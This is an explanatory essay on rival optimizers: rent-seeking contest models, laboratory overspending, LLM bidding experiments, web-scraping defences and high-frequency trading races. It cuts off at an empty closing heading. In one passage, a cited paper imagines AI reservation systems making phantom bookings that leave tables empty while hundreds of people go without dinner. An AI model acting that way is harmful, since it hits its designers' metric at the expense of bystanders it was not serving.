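# Opposed optimizers: when they check each other, collude, or use up what they share

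## What can happen when agents pull in opposite directions

Two agents are opposed when both can affect the same thing but want different outcomes for it. Firms compete for the same customers, parties fight over the same law, and AI companies copy web pages whose owners are trying to keep them out. Economists, game theorists and AI safety researchers study such rivalries. Courts, markets and elections set self-interested parties against one another in the hope of a better result than any of them would have produced alone. This often works, but rivals can also collude at someone else's expense or use up something they both need.

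When two agents push a variable in opposite directions, their efforts can cancel in that variable while adding up in every other variable they affect. Suppose one agent pushes the variable up by *a* and the other pushes it down by *b*. The variable moves by *a* − *b*, but the total effort is *a* + *b*. If both push with a strength of 10, the variable stays where it was despite 20 units of effort. Similarly, if a heater and an air conditioner run at opposite ends of an office, the temperature barely changes, but the building pays to run both machines, and the noise of one does not cancel the noise of the other.

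In a 1997 tug of war in Taipei with 1,600 participants, the rope snapped and injured 42 people, two of whom lost an arm (Moulton and Oliveri, 2024, *The mathematics and mechanics of tug of war*). Snopes' *Tug of War Dismemberment* (1998) estimates the force at 80,000 kg or more, on a rope that could bear about 26,000 kg. In a deadlock, the tension in the rope equals the pull of one team, not the sum of both, although the teams' efforts do add up. Even if the 80,000 kg counts both teams, half of it is still far more than the rope could bear. Moulton and Oliveri also model a match between two players and find that weight decides a static contest almost regardless of technique. A lighter player who pulls harder with the arms or leans further back mainly raises the tension in the rope and comes closer to slipping.

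Neither team in Taipei could win by protecting the rope, so neither did. The economist Robin Hanson described a related pattern in *Policy Tug-O-War*, an Overcoming Bias essay about political argument. Policy can vary in many ways, but people publicly fight over only a few of them, which Hanson calls the ropes. Anyone who pulls along a rope meets a team pulling back, but few people resist someone who pulls it sideways. Hanson offers this as advice on improving policy, but a side effect is also a sideways pull, and it can build up because few people resist it.

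Agents working against each other can reach a good outcome and still waste effort maintaining it. *The Invisible Hand of Politics* (McMurray, 2025) models citizens who can each spend effort to move policy towards their own favourite, with those furthest from the current policy trying hardest. Policy settles where the leftward and rightward efforts balance. In the basic version, where influence takes everyone the same effort, this is also the policy that does the most good for the citizens overall. They keep spending effort even though policy no longer moves. They would all gain if everyone stopped, but nobody can credibly promise to stop.

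McMurray also finds that making effort easier makes things worse, because people pull harder, the policy stays the same and the waste grows. This would be bad news about AI, which makes many kinds of effort easier, but the result depends on how the model combines people's efforts. McMurray notes that a similar model by Duggan and Gao has the opposite implication, with people exerting the same effort and finding it less of a burden. Efforts add up in McMurray's model, while in Duggan and Gao's they crowd one another, so each counts for less.

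### The basic terms

An optimizer, in the broad sense, is any agent or process that picks its actions to raise some score, such as profit, reward or votes. An example is a script that tries different prices in an online shop and keeps whichever earns the most. AI safety researchers often use the word more narrowly, following *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that do well on an objective represented inside it. The broad sense suits rivalries better because a company or a crude script can drain a shared resource whether or not it searches this way.

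Game theory studies choices in which the best action for one agent depends on what the others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with a person who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one lies under a cliff that drops rocks, and one is full of cobras. If the rocks and cobras are the only concern, the traveller can estimate the dangers and choose. But if a pursuer with a gun waits on the far bank and tries to guess which bridge the traveller will take, the safe bridge is no longer the obvious choice, because the pursuer has reason to watch it. The pursuer can also work out any reason the traveller might have for preferring another bridge.

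The chase is roughly a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other side's loss. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or both can lose, as when two airlines fight a price war and both lose money. Most real rivalries are general-sum. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that in the vast majority of real interactions, the agents' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. Even a tug of war is zero-sum only if effort is ignored, because both teams would prefer to reach the same final position with less pulling.

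A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Everybody driving on the right is one, and so is everybody driving on the left. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a version in which Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one, and either cap rather than none. Each must either keep their cap or give it to the other. Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off keeping his, and the same holds for Rose. So both keep what they have, although both would rather have swapped. Two deadlocked teams are in much the same position. Both would prefer that each side halve its effort, but either would lose by easing off alone.

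Repetition can change this. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) defines a repeated game as one in which the players make the same decision over and over in the same environment. If Bill and Rose meet every week with new caps and Bill keeps his one week, Rose can keep hers the next, and that prospect may be enough to make Bill hand his over.

The remaining terms describe what rivals compete for and what their competition damages. A rent is a prize that already exists, so competing for it moves value without creating any. Two siblings who each spend 50,000 dollars on lawyers over an inherited house end up with the same house and 100,000 dollars less between them. An external cost is harm that an action does to people who did not choose it, such as the sleep neighbours lose when two bars compete by turning up the music. A commons is a resource that many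 can use, that use can deplete, and that no user owns. The textbook example is a lake open to every fishing boat, which can keep feeding a town only if the boats leave enough fish to breed.

### One pair of rivals, three outcomes

Opposed optimizers can end up in a mutual check, in collusion or in joint depletion. In a mutual check, each side's effort limits the harm or error the other could otherwise get away with. In collusion, rivals, or a checker and the party it is supposed to check, hold back against each other in a way that harms a third party, whether or not they agreed to do so. In joint depletion, the rivals use up or destroy something they all need.

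Hammond and colleagues use slightly different categories because they classify only failures, and a mutual check is not a failure. They count as conflict any outcome, among agents whose interests partly overlap, that could be improved for at least one agent without making any other worse off. This includes depleting a shared resource, as well as lawsuits and wars. They define collusion as cooperation between agents that people wanted to compete, such as sellers in a market.

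The outcome can change even if the rivals do not. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, take the idea further. They imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco when three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure seats for their own users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and prices climb with the apparent demand. Every system performs flawlessly by the measure its designers gave it, yet the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people who cannot get dinner.

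The outcome for two such services depends on the rules around them. If cancelling is free and nobody can tell a phantom booking from a real one, a service that books honestly loses users to one that does not, and the resulting waste of tables is joint depletion. If restaurants instead charge for unused bookings and reward either service for exposing the other's phantom bookings, each has a reason to check its rival's reservations, and their rivalry helps to fill tables. If the two services can watch each other's fees from minute to minute and no newcomer can enter the market, each may learn that undercutting the other brings swift retaliation, and stop doing it. Diners then pay more for every reservation, though no table need stand empty. Collusion can thus spare a shared resource while overcharging customers, so how one judges it depends on whose losses one counts.

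A game can also be zero-sum between two players and still harm other people. If the two services care only about winning subscribers from a fixed pool, every subscriber one gains is one the other loses. But "zero-sum" describes only the services' gains and losses, and leaves out the restaurant with empty tables and the family that called and was told everything was full. Bystanders may even be worse off than in a general-sum game. Two players with wholly opposed interests have nothing to gain from a truce, so neither has a reason of its own to stop.

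The fight over web scraping has bystanders of this kind, although it is not zero-sum. AI companies send out crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, and many site owners want to shut them out. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) announced a tool from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. To waste the resources of crawlers that ignore a site's instructions to stay away, the tool serves them AI-generated decoy pages that are not meant for human readers. The Decoder's *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers* quotes a passage in which the company says that simply blocking a bot alerts its operator and leads to "a never-ending arms race".

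Publishers have also begun to shut out the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves copies of web pages, because they fear AI companies will take their articles from it. The news site Techdirt reported in June 2026 that Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, had counted more than 340 local news sites in the United States limiting the archive's access. These limits also affect people who use the archive to look up old local news and had no part in the dispute. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, treat the open web as a commons and write that scraping and the defences against it have already measurably reduced how much information is openly available. Their organisations, Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, champion an open internet, and a publisher might well describe the same defences as protecting its property. The web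 is also an unusual commons, because reading a page does not use it up, and much of the depletion comes from owners restricting access in response to scraping.

### What decides between the outcomes

Four questions do most of the work of telling such cases apart.

1. Does the contest create anything of value? The siblings' lawsuit does not, since the house was there before. McMurray's political struggle does, because it moves policy closer to what people want, and so does a price war that leaves passengers with cheaper flights. Where a contest creates nothing, all the effort is loss and what remains to ask is how large the loss gets, which economists often study by treating each side's spending as the purchase of lottery tickets for the prize.

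2. What does the effort use up, and who pays? Rivals who burn only their own money have some reason to economise. The reason is weaker when the cost falls on a commons, because each of them bears only part of the damage, and it disappears when the whole cost falls on outsiders. A small contest with a large external cost can therefore do more harm than an expensive one that the contestants pay for themselves.

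3. Can the rivals observe and punish each other? A side that eases off needs to know whether the other has done the same, and needs some response if it has not. This ability is useful to fishing crews who want to save their lake and equally useful to sellers who want to keep prices up. In both cases restraint lasts only while the punishment to come outweighs the gain from cheating now. Making rivals more transparent to each other is thus a good idea in some settings and a bad one in others.

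4. Does a third party judge the contest or set its rules? A rule-maker can limit how much each side may spend, or charge the rivals for damage that they would otherwise ignore. A judge can make effort useful by rewarding the side with the better evidence. But a judge is also something new to optimize against. If the judge makes predictable mistakes, the contestants may do better by exploiting them than by being right, and a judge or inspector whose income depends on one of the parties has a reason to go easy on that party.

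## Laboratory contests for a fixed prize

The economist Gordon Tullock drew attention to the cost of competing for rents in a 1967 article on tariffs, monopolies and theft. A burglary only moves property from one person to another, but burglars buy tools and householders buy locks, and none of that spending produces anything. Tullock argued that the money firms spend to obtain a tariff or a monopoly likewise produces nothing. Anne Krueger named this competition rent-seeking in a 1974 article on import licences. Nathaniel and Hassin (2026), in *A Resource Allocation Tournament*, credit Krueger with showing that the losses from rent-seeking can substantially exceed those from the trade restrictions themselves.

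Krueger and, in 1975, the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that if anyone can enter a contest, the contestants will together spend the full value of the prize, because a newcomer can profit by joining as long as total spending is lower. According to Cornes and Hartley's *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (2002), Tullock replied in 1980 that this conclusion can "explain too much" and pointed to cases in which rivals seemed to spend far less than the prize was worth. Tullock also proposed a simple model in which contestants together spend only part of the prize's value, and it became experimenters' favourite.

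### Buying tickets for the prize

A contest is a competition in which everyone spends effort that they can't get back, win or lose, and more effort raises the chance of winning. In Tullock's version, the lottery contest, a contestant's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's total effort. It works like a raffle, where someone who holds three of the ten tickets sold has a 30% chance of winning and nobody gets their ticket money back.

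Sheremeta (2014), in *Behavior in Contests*, sets out the standard solution. Suppose *n* contestants compete for a prize worth *V*, and each dollar buys one unit of effort. If one contestant spends *x* and the others together spend *Y*, that contestant's expected profit is

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

Spending slightly more raises the expected winnings by *V* × *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² per extra dollar. The best *x* is the one at which this gain equals the dollar it costs:

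*V* × *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1.

Identical contestants spend the same amount in equilibrium, so *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x* and *x* + *Y* = *nx*. Putting these into the condition gives (*n* − 1)*V*/(*n*²*x*) = 1, and therefore

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*².

Together, the *n* contestants spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*. The dissipation rate, which is total spending divided by the value of the prize, *V*, is (*n* − 1)/*n*.

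With two players and an $8 prize, each spends $2, so together they waste half the prize. Each has an even chance of winning, which is worth $4, and so expects a profit of $2. Neither can do better by changing only their own spending. Against a rival who spends $2, spending $1 brings an expected profit of about $1.67, and spending $3 brings $1.80. If both spent nothing and a coin toss decided the winner, each could expect $4, but either could then take the whole prize by spending a cent.

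When more people compete, each spends less, but together they waste more. Four people competing for $8 spend $1.50 each and waste $6 in total, and ten spend 72 cents each and waste $7.20 in total. The dissipation rate approaches Posner's 100% as the number of contestants grows, but never reaches it.

In an all-pay auction, two people are enough for average spending to equal the whole prize. The highest bidder wins for certain, and everyone pays what they bid. No fixed pair of bids is stable. If one player always bid $5 for the $8 prize, the other would bid $5.01. If one always bid $8, the other would bid nothing, and the first would then do better to bid a cent. In equilibrium, both players therefore bid at random, with every amount between zero and $8 equally likely. A bid of *b* then wins with probability *b*/8 and earns 8 × *b*/8 − *b* = 0 on average, whatever *b* is. Each player bids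 $4 on average, so the average total is the full $8. In a single auction, both may bid $7 and spend $14 between them, but the average total cannot exceed the prize in equilibrium, as Cornes and Hartley explain, because anyone can stay out and lose nothing.

The two models differ in how much a small lead in spending helps. In a lottery contest, someone who spends 1% more than a rival wins only slightly more often, while in an all-pay auction that person always wins. Contestants waste less of the prize when luck matters more. Cornes and Hartley show that if a contestant's chances depend on the square root of their spending, the dissipation rate is half that of a lottery, so two rivals waste a quarter of the prize. Races in which the first to arrive takes everything, such as those between high-speed traders, are closer to the all-pay auction.

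Posner's claim also looks more plausible if the cost of entry is what limits the number of contestants. Suppose it costs $2 to enter the lottery contest for $8. Two entrants can each expect to make $2 before the fee, which exactly covers it. A third would stay out, because entering would reduce that expected profit to 89 cents each. The two entrants spend $4 on effort and $4 on entry, which together equal the whole prize. With a fee of $1.50, there are still two entrants, but they spend only $7 in total. Cornes and Hartley show that when entry costs are small, entry and effort together typically consume almost the whole prize.

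### Unequal rivals and long contests

Rivals waste less when one of them values the prize more than the other. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the equilibrium for any set of valuations. With two contestants, its formula reduces to total spending equal to the product of the two valuations divided by their sum. If the prize is worth 12 to one contestant and 4 to the other, the first spends 2.25 and the second 0.75, for a total of 48/16 = 3. If it is worth 8 to both, they spend 64/16 = 4. The average valuation is the same in both cases, but the contestant who values the prize at 4 has little reason to spend much, which lets the stronger rival ease off. A third person would join the unequal pair only if the prize were worth more than 3 to them.

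The unequal contest also tends to give the prize to the contestant who values it more, who wins three times out of four. The prize is then worth 10 on average to the winner, or 7 after subtracting the spending. A free coin toss would still have been better, at 8. With valuations of 12 and 2, however, the contest is better, yielding about 8.9 compared with 7 for the coin toss.

Inequality can also develop during a contest. Suppose the two players with the $8 prize play a best-of-three series, with a separate lottery contest in each game. A third game would be the same as the original contest, so each player could expect to make $2 from it. In the second game, the leader is therefore playing for $6, the difference between $8 and $2, while the other player is playing for $2, the difference between $2 and nothing. These stakes have the same ratio as 12 against 4, and the players spend only $1.50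 between them on the second game. The player who lost the first game can expect to make 12.5 cents from the rest of the series. Over the whole series, the players spend an average of $5.13 between them, or 64% of the prize, compared with 50% in a single game.

Whether a longer series eventually wastes the whole prize depends on whether an early lead lasts, as Deng, Fu and colleagues prove in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026). In their model, two players fight a sequence of battles, each decided partly by luck and partly by the effort spent on it. In a best-of series, or a tug-of-war in which a player must get a certain number of wins ahead, total spending stays below a fixed fraction of the prize however long the contest is, because the player who falls behind gets discouraged and the leader coasts. In both formats, only the number of wins matters, not their order,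 so an early win counts until the end.

The result is different if the prize goes to the first player to win 20 battles in a row, for example. One loss wipes out a streak of 19 wins, so the player behind always has a reason to go on. As the required streak gets longer, total spending approaches the full value of the prize. Deng and colleagues show that the same happens in a very long tug-of-war if the score has some chance of resetting to zero after each battle. They find that, in general, waste is nearly total exactly when each player is almost certain to be far behind at some point before the contest ends. They compare this to markets in which new technology keeps overturning the leader, as smartphones did to Nokia. The analogy is imperfect because "waste" in the model means only effort relative to the prize, while rivals in a technology market may also produce something useful to others.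 This is one reason not to apply a rent-seeking model directly to spending by AI companies.

### Cheaper effort

So far one dollar has bought one unit of effort. Suppose instead that each unit costs *c*, so that a contestant's expected profit is *V* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *cx*. The same steps as before give an equilibrium effort of

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/(*cn*²).

Each contestant spends *cx*, which is (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², the same as before. Halving *c* doubles effort and leaves spending unchanged. In the contest for $8, each player buys two units when a unit costs $1 and four when it costs 50 cents, and spends $2 either way. Each player still has an even chance of winning and the same expected profit. Cheaper effort thus leaves these contestants no better or worse off, whereas in McMurray's model of politics it made citizens worse off.

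Tullock's model implies that if each unit of effort does a fixed amount of harm to people outside the contest, halving the cost of effort doubles that harm. This is a deduction from the model, not an experimental result. Suppose each document filed in the two siblings' lawsuit over a house takes a judge an hour to read. If drafting becomes half as expensive, the siblings' legal bills stay the same, but their lawyers file twice as many documents and the judge has twice as much to read.

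The value of the prize limits what the contestants spend, but not the external cost. Suppose each unit of effort does 25 cents of harm. When a unit costs $1, the two players buy four units between them and do $1 of harm. When it costs 10 cents, they still spend only $4 in total, but they buy 40 units and do $10 of harm, which is more than the $8 prize is worth.

The deduction assumes that the prize is fixed, that harm rises in proportion to effort and that effort gets cheaper for everyone. If the cost of effort halves for only one of the two players, a formula from Cornes and Hartley implies that total spending falls from $4 to about $3.56, because the players are no longer evenly matched. Total effort still rises, from 4 units to 5.33, so the harm grows by a third instead of doubling. The fall in spending, taken alone, would wrongly suggest that the problem had become smaller.

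### What people do in the laboratory

Edward Millner and Michael Pratt ran the first laboratory test of the lottery contest in 1989. Participants competed in pairs for $8 and changed opponents each period. They spent an average of $2.24 each, compared with the predicted $2, so the dissipation rate was 56% instead of 50%.

An overspend of 12% is small compared with later results. In a 2013 survey of 30 contest experiments, Sheremeta found a median overspend of 72% relative to equilibrium. At that rate, two contestants would waste 86% of the prize instead of 50%, and four would waste 129% instead of 75%. In several experiments, participants lost money on average, although they could have guaranteed a better result by spending nothing.

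One explanation for the overspending is that people like to win. In an experiment published in 2010, Sheremeta had students compete in groups of four, 30 times, for a prize of 120. They then played once more for a prize of zero. Sheremeta told them explicitly in the instructions that they would pay for their effort and receive nothing for winning, yet more than 40% of them spent money. Students who spent more on the worthless prize also tended to have spent more on the real one, but the correlation was a modest 0.31, so the joy of winning probably accounts for only some of the overspending.

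*Contests with sequential moves* (2024) estimates the size of the joy of winning. Contestants in groups of three spent about 50% more than predicted, as one would expect if winning were worth an extra half of the money prize to them. But this method can attribute any amount of overspending to joy of winning, because the estimate is whatever value makes the model fit. The contest with no money prize is better evidence because it measures the motive separately.

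People may also care about earning more than the others, in which case a dollar lost by a rival is almost as good to them as a dollar gained. In a 2014 experiment that Sheremeta ran with Shakun Mago and Anya Samak, 67% of participants behaved as if they wanted to earn more than the rest of their group, and 51% behaved as if they valued winning itself.

Others may be making mistakes. A contestant's predicted spending in a lottery contest is never more than a quarter of the prize, while someone who picks an amount at random between zero and the full prize will spend half of it on average. So even errors with no bias towards aggression push spending up.

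A wrong guess about the opponent is a less likely explanation for overspending, at least with two players. If a rival for the $8 prize spends $4, the best reply is about $1.66, and if the rival spends $1, it is about $1.83, both below $2. Someone who expects an aggressive opponent should spend less, so that expectation does not justify overspending.

Sheremeta also discusses several biases, including people's tendency to overweight small probabilities. With 15 contestants, this tendency could raise predicted spending from 93% of the prize to 105%, although as of 2014 no experiment had tied overspending directly to it. Participants who had won the previous round spent more in the next, as if they were on a lucky streak, and those who had earned their stake beforehand spent less than those who got it from the experimenter. Risk aversion does not explain overspending, because the more risk-averse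 participants spent less. When contestants shared the prize in proportion to their effort, overspending almost disappeared. This could mean that people handle probabilities badly, or that they spend extra for the enjoyment of winning, which a shared prize removes.

### Limits on effort

If people make mistakes, lowering an effort cap (a limit on how much each contestant may spend, say or do) should reduce average effort even when the cap stays above the equilibrium. In a 2011 experiment, Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium effort is 22.5. One set of participants could spend up to 60 each and another up to 40. Neither cap would affect contestants who play the equilibrium, but contestants who choose at random would average 30 under the first cap and 20 under the second.

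The actual averages were 29.3 and 21.0. A typical group used up 98% of the prize with the higher cap and 70% with the lower one, slightly less than the predicted 75%. These averages don't establish that the participants chose at random, since a mixture of careful and reckless players could produce the same results. Still, the experiment shows that a limit can save a good deal even if no sensible contestant would want to exceed it.

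The effect of a cap also depends on whether it limits effort or spending. If effort cost half as much in this experiment, equilibrium effort would double to 45, and a limit of 40 units would constrain even people who made no mistakes. A spending limit would allow the extra effort, because the same sum would buy twice as much. If the concern is harm to outsiders, it is therefore better to cap effort, as courts do when they restrict the length of filings and some experimenters do when they set word limits for AI critics.

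Besides effort caps, researchers have tried payments from one side to the other, communication between rivals and letting a random device settle the contest. Sheremeta, who lists these remedies, considered it an open question in 2014 whether any of them work outside the laboratory. It was also unclear whether people overspend as much when the stakes are high and they have to work for the prize instead of choosing a number.

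### Language models as contestants

Whether AI systems overspend in the same way is still unknown. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (May 2026), Teo reviewed 15 studies that compared language models with people in strategic games, and found no published comparison for lottery contests or all-pay auctions. None seems to have appeared since. Teo's follow-up, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026), used two other games, one in which players guess what others will guess and one in which they pay into a common fund.

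Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, had GPT-4 models bid in an all-pay auction, without human bidders for comparison. The models bid in groups of three, each with a private valuation drawn at random from 0 to 99. They bid less than their own valuation 95% of the time and more than it less than 1% of the time. These figures don't establish that the models bid with restraint, because equilibrium bids in such an auction are far below the bidder's valuation. Someone who values the prize at 50 should bid about 8.50, so a bid of 40 would count as an underbid despite being more than four times the equilibrium bid. The models are also several generations old.

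Other recent experiments address the question indirectly. In *Not Yet* (2026), human entrants outperformed language models in a game in which two candidates divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. The budget is fixed and unused trips are worth nothing, so the game cannot show whether players would overspend. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language-model agents tended to cooperate instead of settling into a Nash equilibrium when the prompt covered several rounds and the game was not zero-sum. Agents that cooperated in a lottery contest would waste less than people do, and less than the equilibrium amount. But the results depended on the prompt and the model, and may differ in a lottery contest.

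Teo expects language models to spend close to the equilibrium amount in well-known games, because their training data includes textbook solutions that they can reproduce without working them out. Tullock's contest appears in many textbooks. In unfamiliar games, Teo expects them to make errors that need not resemble human ones. If that is right, a model could do well in a laboratory contest for $8 and still overspend in a lawsuit that has the same structure but looks nothing like the textbook example.

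## High-speed traders racing for the same price

High-speed stock traders compete in something close to an all-pay auction tens of thousands of times a day. The prize is a quote that is briefly out of date, and the firm whose message reaches the exchange first takes all of it.

The contest arises partly because the same stock trades in many places. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, counted 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues for US stocks. Market makers are firms that offer to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. They profit from the gap between the two prices, called the spread. Suppose a market maker offers to buy a stock at $20.00 and sell it at $20.02 on two exchanges, A and B.

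1. A large order on exchange A pushes the price up, and the quotes there become $20.05 and $20.07.
2. On exchange B, the market maker's old offer to sell 1,000 shares at $20.02 is still open.
3. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer. Other fast firms, which have seen the same price change, send orders to buy.
4. Exchange B handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation comes first, nobody gets the shares. If a buy order comes first, the buyer pays $20.02 for shares now worth about $20.06 and gains $40 at the market maker's expense.

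Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. Latency is the delay between an event and a computer's response to it. The snipers in the example have no secret information, since everyone saw the same public price at about the same time. A market maker that is as fast as its rivals still usually loses, because it sends one cancellation against everyone else's buy orders. If it faces five equally fast snipers, its cancellation arrives first only one time in six.

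### Why spending on speed cancels out

A high-speed trading firm's profit depends on how fast it is relative to its rivals. Suppose two equally fast firms each win half the races for a prize of $30 million a year. Either can rent a quicker data link for $10 million. If neither rents it, each makes $15 million. If only one does, it wins every race and makes $20 million after paying for the link, while the other makes nothing. If both do, they still win half the races each and make $5 million each. Each firm makes more by renting the link whatever the other does, so both rent it, and each ends up $10 million worse off than if neither had.

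Trading firms have spent a great deal on speed. Aquilina and colleagues list microwave links, undersea cables, trading programs built into hardware, and property next to exchanges or even on their roofs. In 2010, a company called Spread Networks finished a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million. It cut the round-trip time for data from 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13, but microwave links soon made it obsolete.

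Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, examined how this spending affected the profits traders were competing for. They compared a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with a fund that tracks the same index. The futures trade in Chicago and the fund in New York. Over minutes the two prices move almost together, but over a single millisecond they are nearly unrelated, so one is often briefly out of date. In 2005 the typical opportunity to profit from this lasted 97 milliseconds. By 2011 it lasted 7, yet the typical profit per opportunity had barely changed. Competition usually shrinks an easy profit, but here it only raised the speed a firm needed to collect one. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

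They trace the prize to the design of the exchanges, which accept orders at any instant and process them one by one. Even if ten firms had identical equipment and saw a price change at the same moment, the exchange would still process one message first, and its sender would win the whole prize. Better technology can't end the race, because a firm can always win by a smaller margin of time.

### Finding the losers

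For years nobody knew how much latency arbitrage was worth across a whole market, because the usual trading records leave out failed attempts. They list only the orders, cancellations and trades that went through, so a purchase looks the same whether five other firms tried to buy the shares or none did.

Aquilina and colleagues identified the missing firms, those that lost a race, from the messages sent between traders and the London Stock Exchange. A sniper who arrives too late gets a notice that the order has expired, and a market maker who is too slow gets a notice that the cancellation has failed. The Financial Conduct Authority, the British market regulator, used its legal powers to obtain the messages for the 350 largest listed companies. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015. A single clock stamped each message as it reached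 the outer edge of the exchange's network, where the researchers timed the races.

Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same share at the same price, at least one of them was trying to trade, and some succeeded while others failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, usually within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never more than 500. For an average company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's 100 largest, chance alone would put two suitable messages within 500 microseconds of each other about four times a day. The researchers found 537 races a day, or about one a minute.

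The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races the loser's message reached the exchange first, but the winner's message got through the exchange's internal systems sooner. For the average FTSE 100 share, the races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds in an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day and accounted for about a fifth of all trading.

Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the race wins and more than 80% of the losses. The firm with the second-most wins won 18% of the races and was the first loser in another 27%. We would expect this pattern in a contest among near equals, where slower firms hardly ever compete and the fast ones each win some of the time.

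Snipers won about 90% of the races. In the other 10%, the firm that posted the quote cancelled it in time. The top six firms did about 80% of the trading against stale quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes, so much of the money moved from slower firms to faster ones.

### How the cost reaches investors

A market maker that expects to be sniped quotes a wider spread to recover its losses from other investors. Suppose that in an hour it trades 10,000 shares with ordinary investors and loses $40 to snipers on each of two occasions. It has to recover $80 from those investors, or 0.8 cents a share. This cost is external because the investors pay it without taking part in the race.

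The average race in London was worth only about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the winner had lost money a second later, but there were about 71,000 races a day. On a £10,000 trade outside the races, the spread cost an investor a little over £3, of which Aquilina and colleagues attribute about 53 pence to latency arbitrage. They conclude that eliminating it would make trading 17% cheaper by this measure. The estimate depends heavily on how close together messages must be to count as a race. The saving falls to 7% with a limit of 50 microseconds and rises to 42% with a limit of 3 milliseconds.

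Extending the London results to stock markets worldwide gives an estimate of about $5 billion a year at stake, within a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This assumes that races are as costly elsewhere as in London, and it leaves out bonds, currencies, futures and options. The estimate doesn't include what firms spend to win the races, so the share of the prize used up in competing for it is unknown. Because so few firms are in serious contention, they may well keep a good part of the money as profit.

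The writer Michael Lewis called the market "rigged", while a lobbyist for high-speed traders called widespread latency arbitrage a "myth". Aquilina and colleagues find some truth in both views. Households saving for retirement need not worry about half a basis point (0.005%), but a 17% saving on the cost of trading would matter to a large investor.

### Changing the rules

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at the single price where supply meets demand. The order of arrival within each interval would not matter.

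In the earlier example, suppose the price on exchange A changes halfway through an interval on exchange B. The market maker then has 50 milliseconds to cancel its offer at $20.02, so a sniper who is 100 microseconds faster gains nothing. Being faster helps only if the price changes so late in the interval that the sniper's order arrives in time but the market maker's cancellation doesn't, which happens with one price change in a thousand. Even then, several snipers would have to outbid one another for the shares, pushing the price towards $20.06 and leaving most of the $40 with the market maker.

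A speed bump leaves continuous trading in place but delays some or all messages. Delaying every message equally does nothing by itself, because they still arrive in the same order. IEX, a US exchange that sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, therefore combines the delay with software that updates quotes from inside the exchange. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026), the coil delays orders by 350 microseconds, while information takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. IEX's software can often detect a price change elsewhere and correct a stale quote before a sniper's order gets through the coil.

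Another kind of speed bump delays only the orders that would trade against existing quotes. The exchange company Cboe proposed a four-millisecond delay of this kind for its EDGA exchange, as Markets Media's *Everything Slow Is New Again* reported. Coalition Greenwich argues for such a delay, which gives market makers time to withdraw quotes before faster traders can trade against them. But it also lets them withdraw a quote after someone has tried to accept it, so investors can't rely as much on the prices they see. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rejected Cboe's proposal in 2020.

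### The defence of fast trading

Trading became much cheaper as computers replaced people on trading floors. In a 2011 study of the New York Stock Exchange, Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads on large stocks and made quotes more informative. Fast firms also carry news from one market to another. In the example, the sniper's purchase helps bring exchange B's price into line with exchange A's.

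Aquilina and colleagues accept that the change was good for investors on the whole. But most of the fall in trading costs came in the 1990s and early 2000s, before traders were competing over microseconds. If the winner of a typical London race had not taken part, the runner-up would have corrected the price 5 to 10 microseconds later. Probably no investor or company would make a better decision for having the right price that much sooner. Batch auctions would also let trading algorithms keep doing the useful parts of their work, such as posting quotes and comparing prices across markets.

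A better argument for speed is that market makers can offer a narrower spread if they can cancel their quotes before snipers trade against them. This requires being faster than the snipers, so when both groups upgrade, the added protection cancels out. In London the two groups overlapped. Two of the top six firms posted many quotes as well as sniping, and they made 61% of the successful cancellations in races. The other four sniped about five times as much as they supplied liquidity.

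The practical effect of batch auctions is less certain. The 17% saving was calculated from London data, not measured in a trial, and it assumes that market makers would pass on the whole benefit.

### Exchanges and regulators up to 2026

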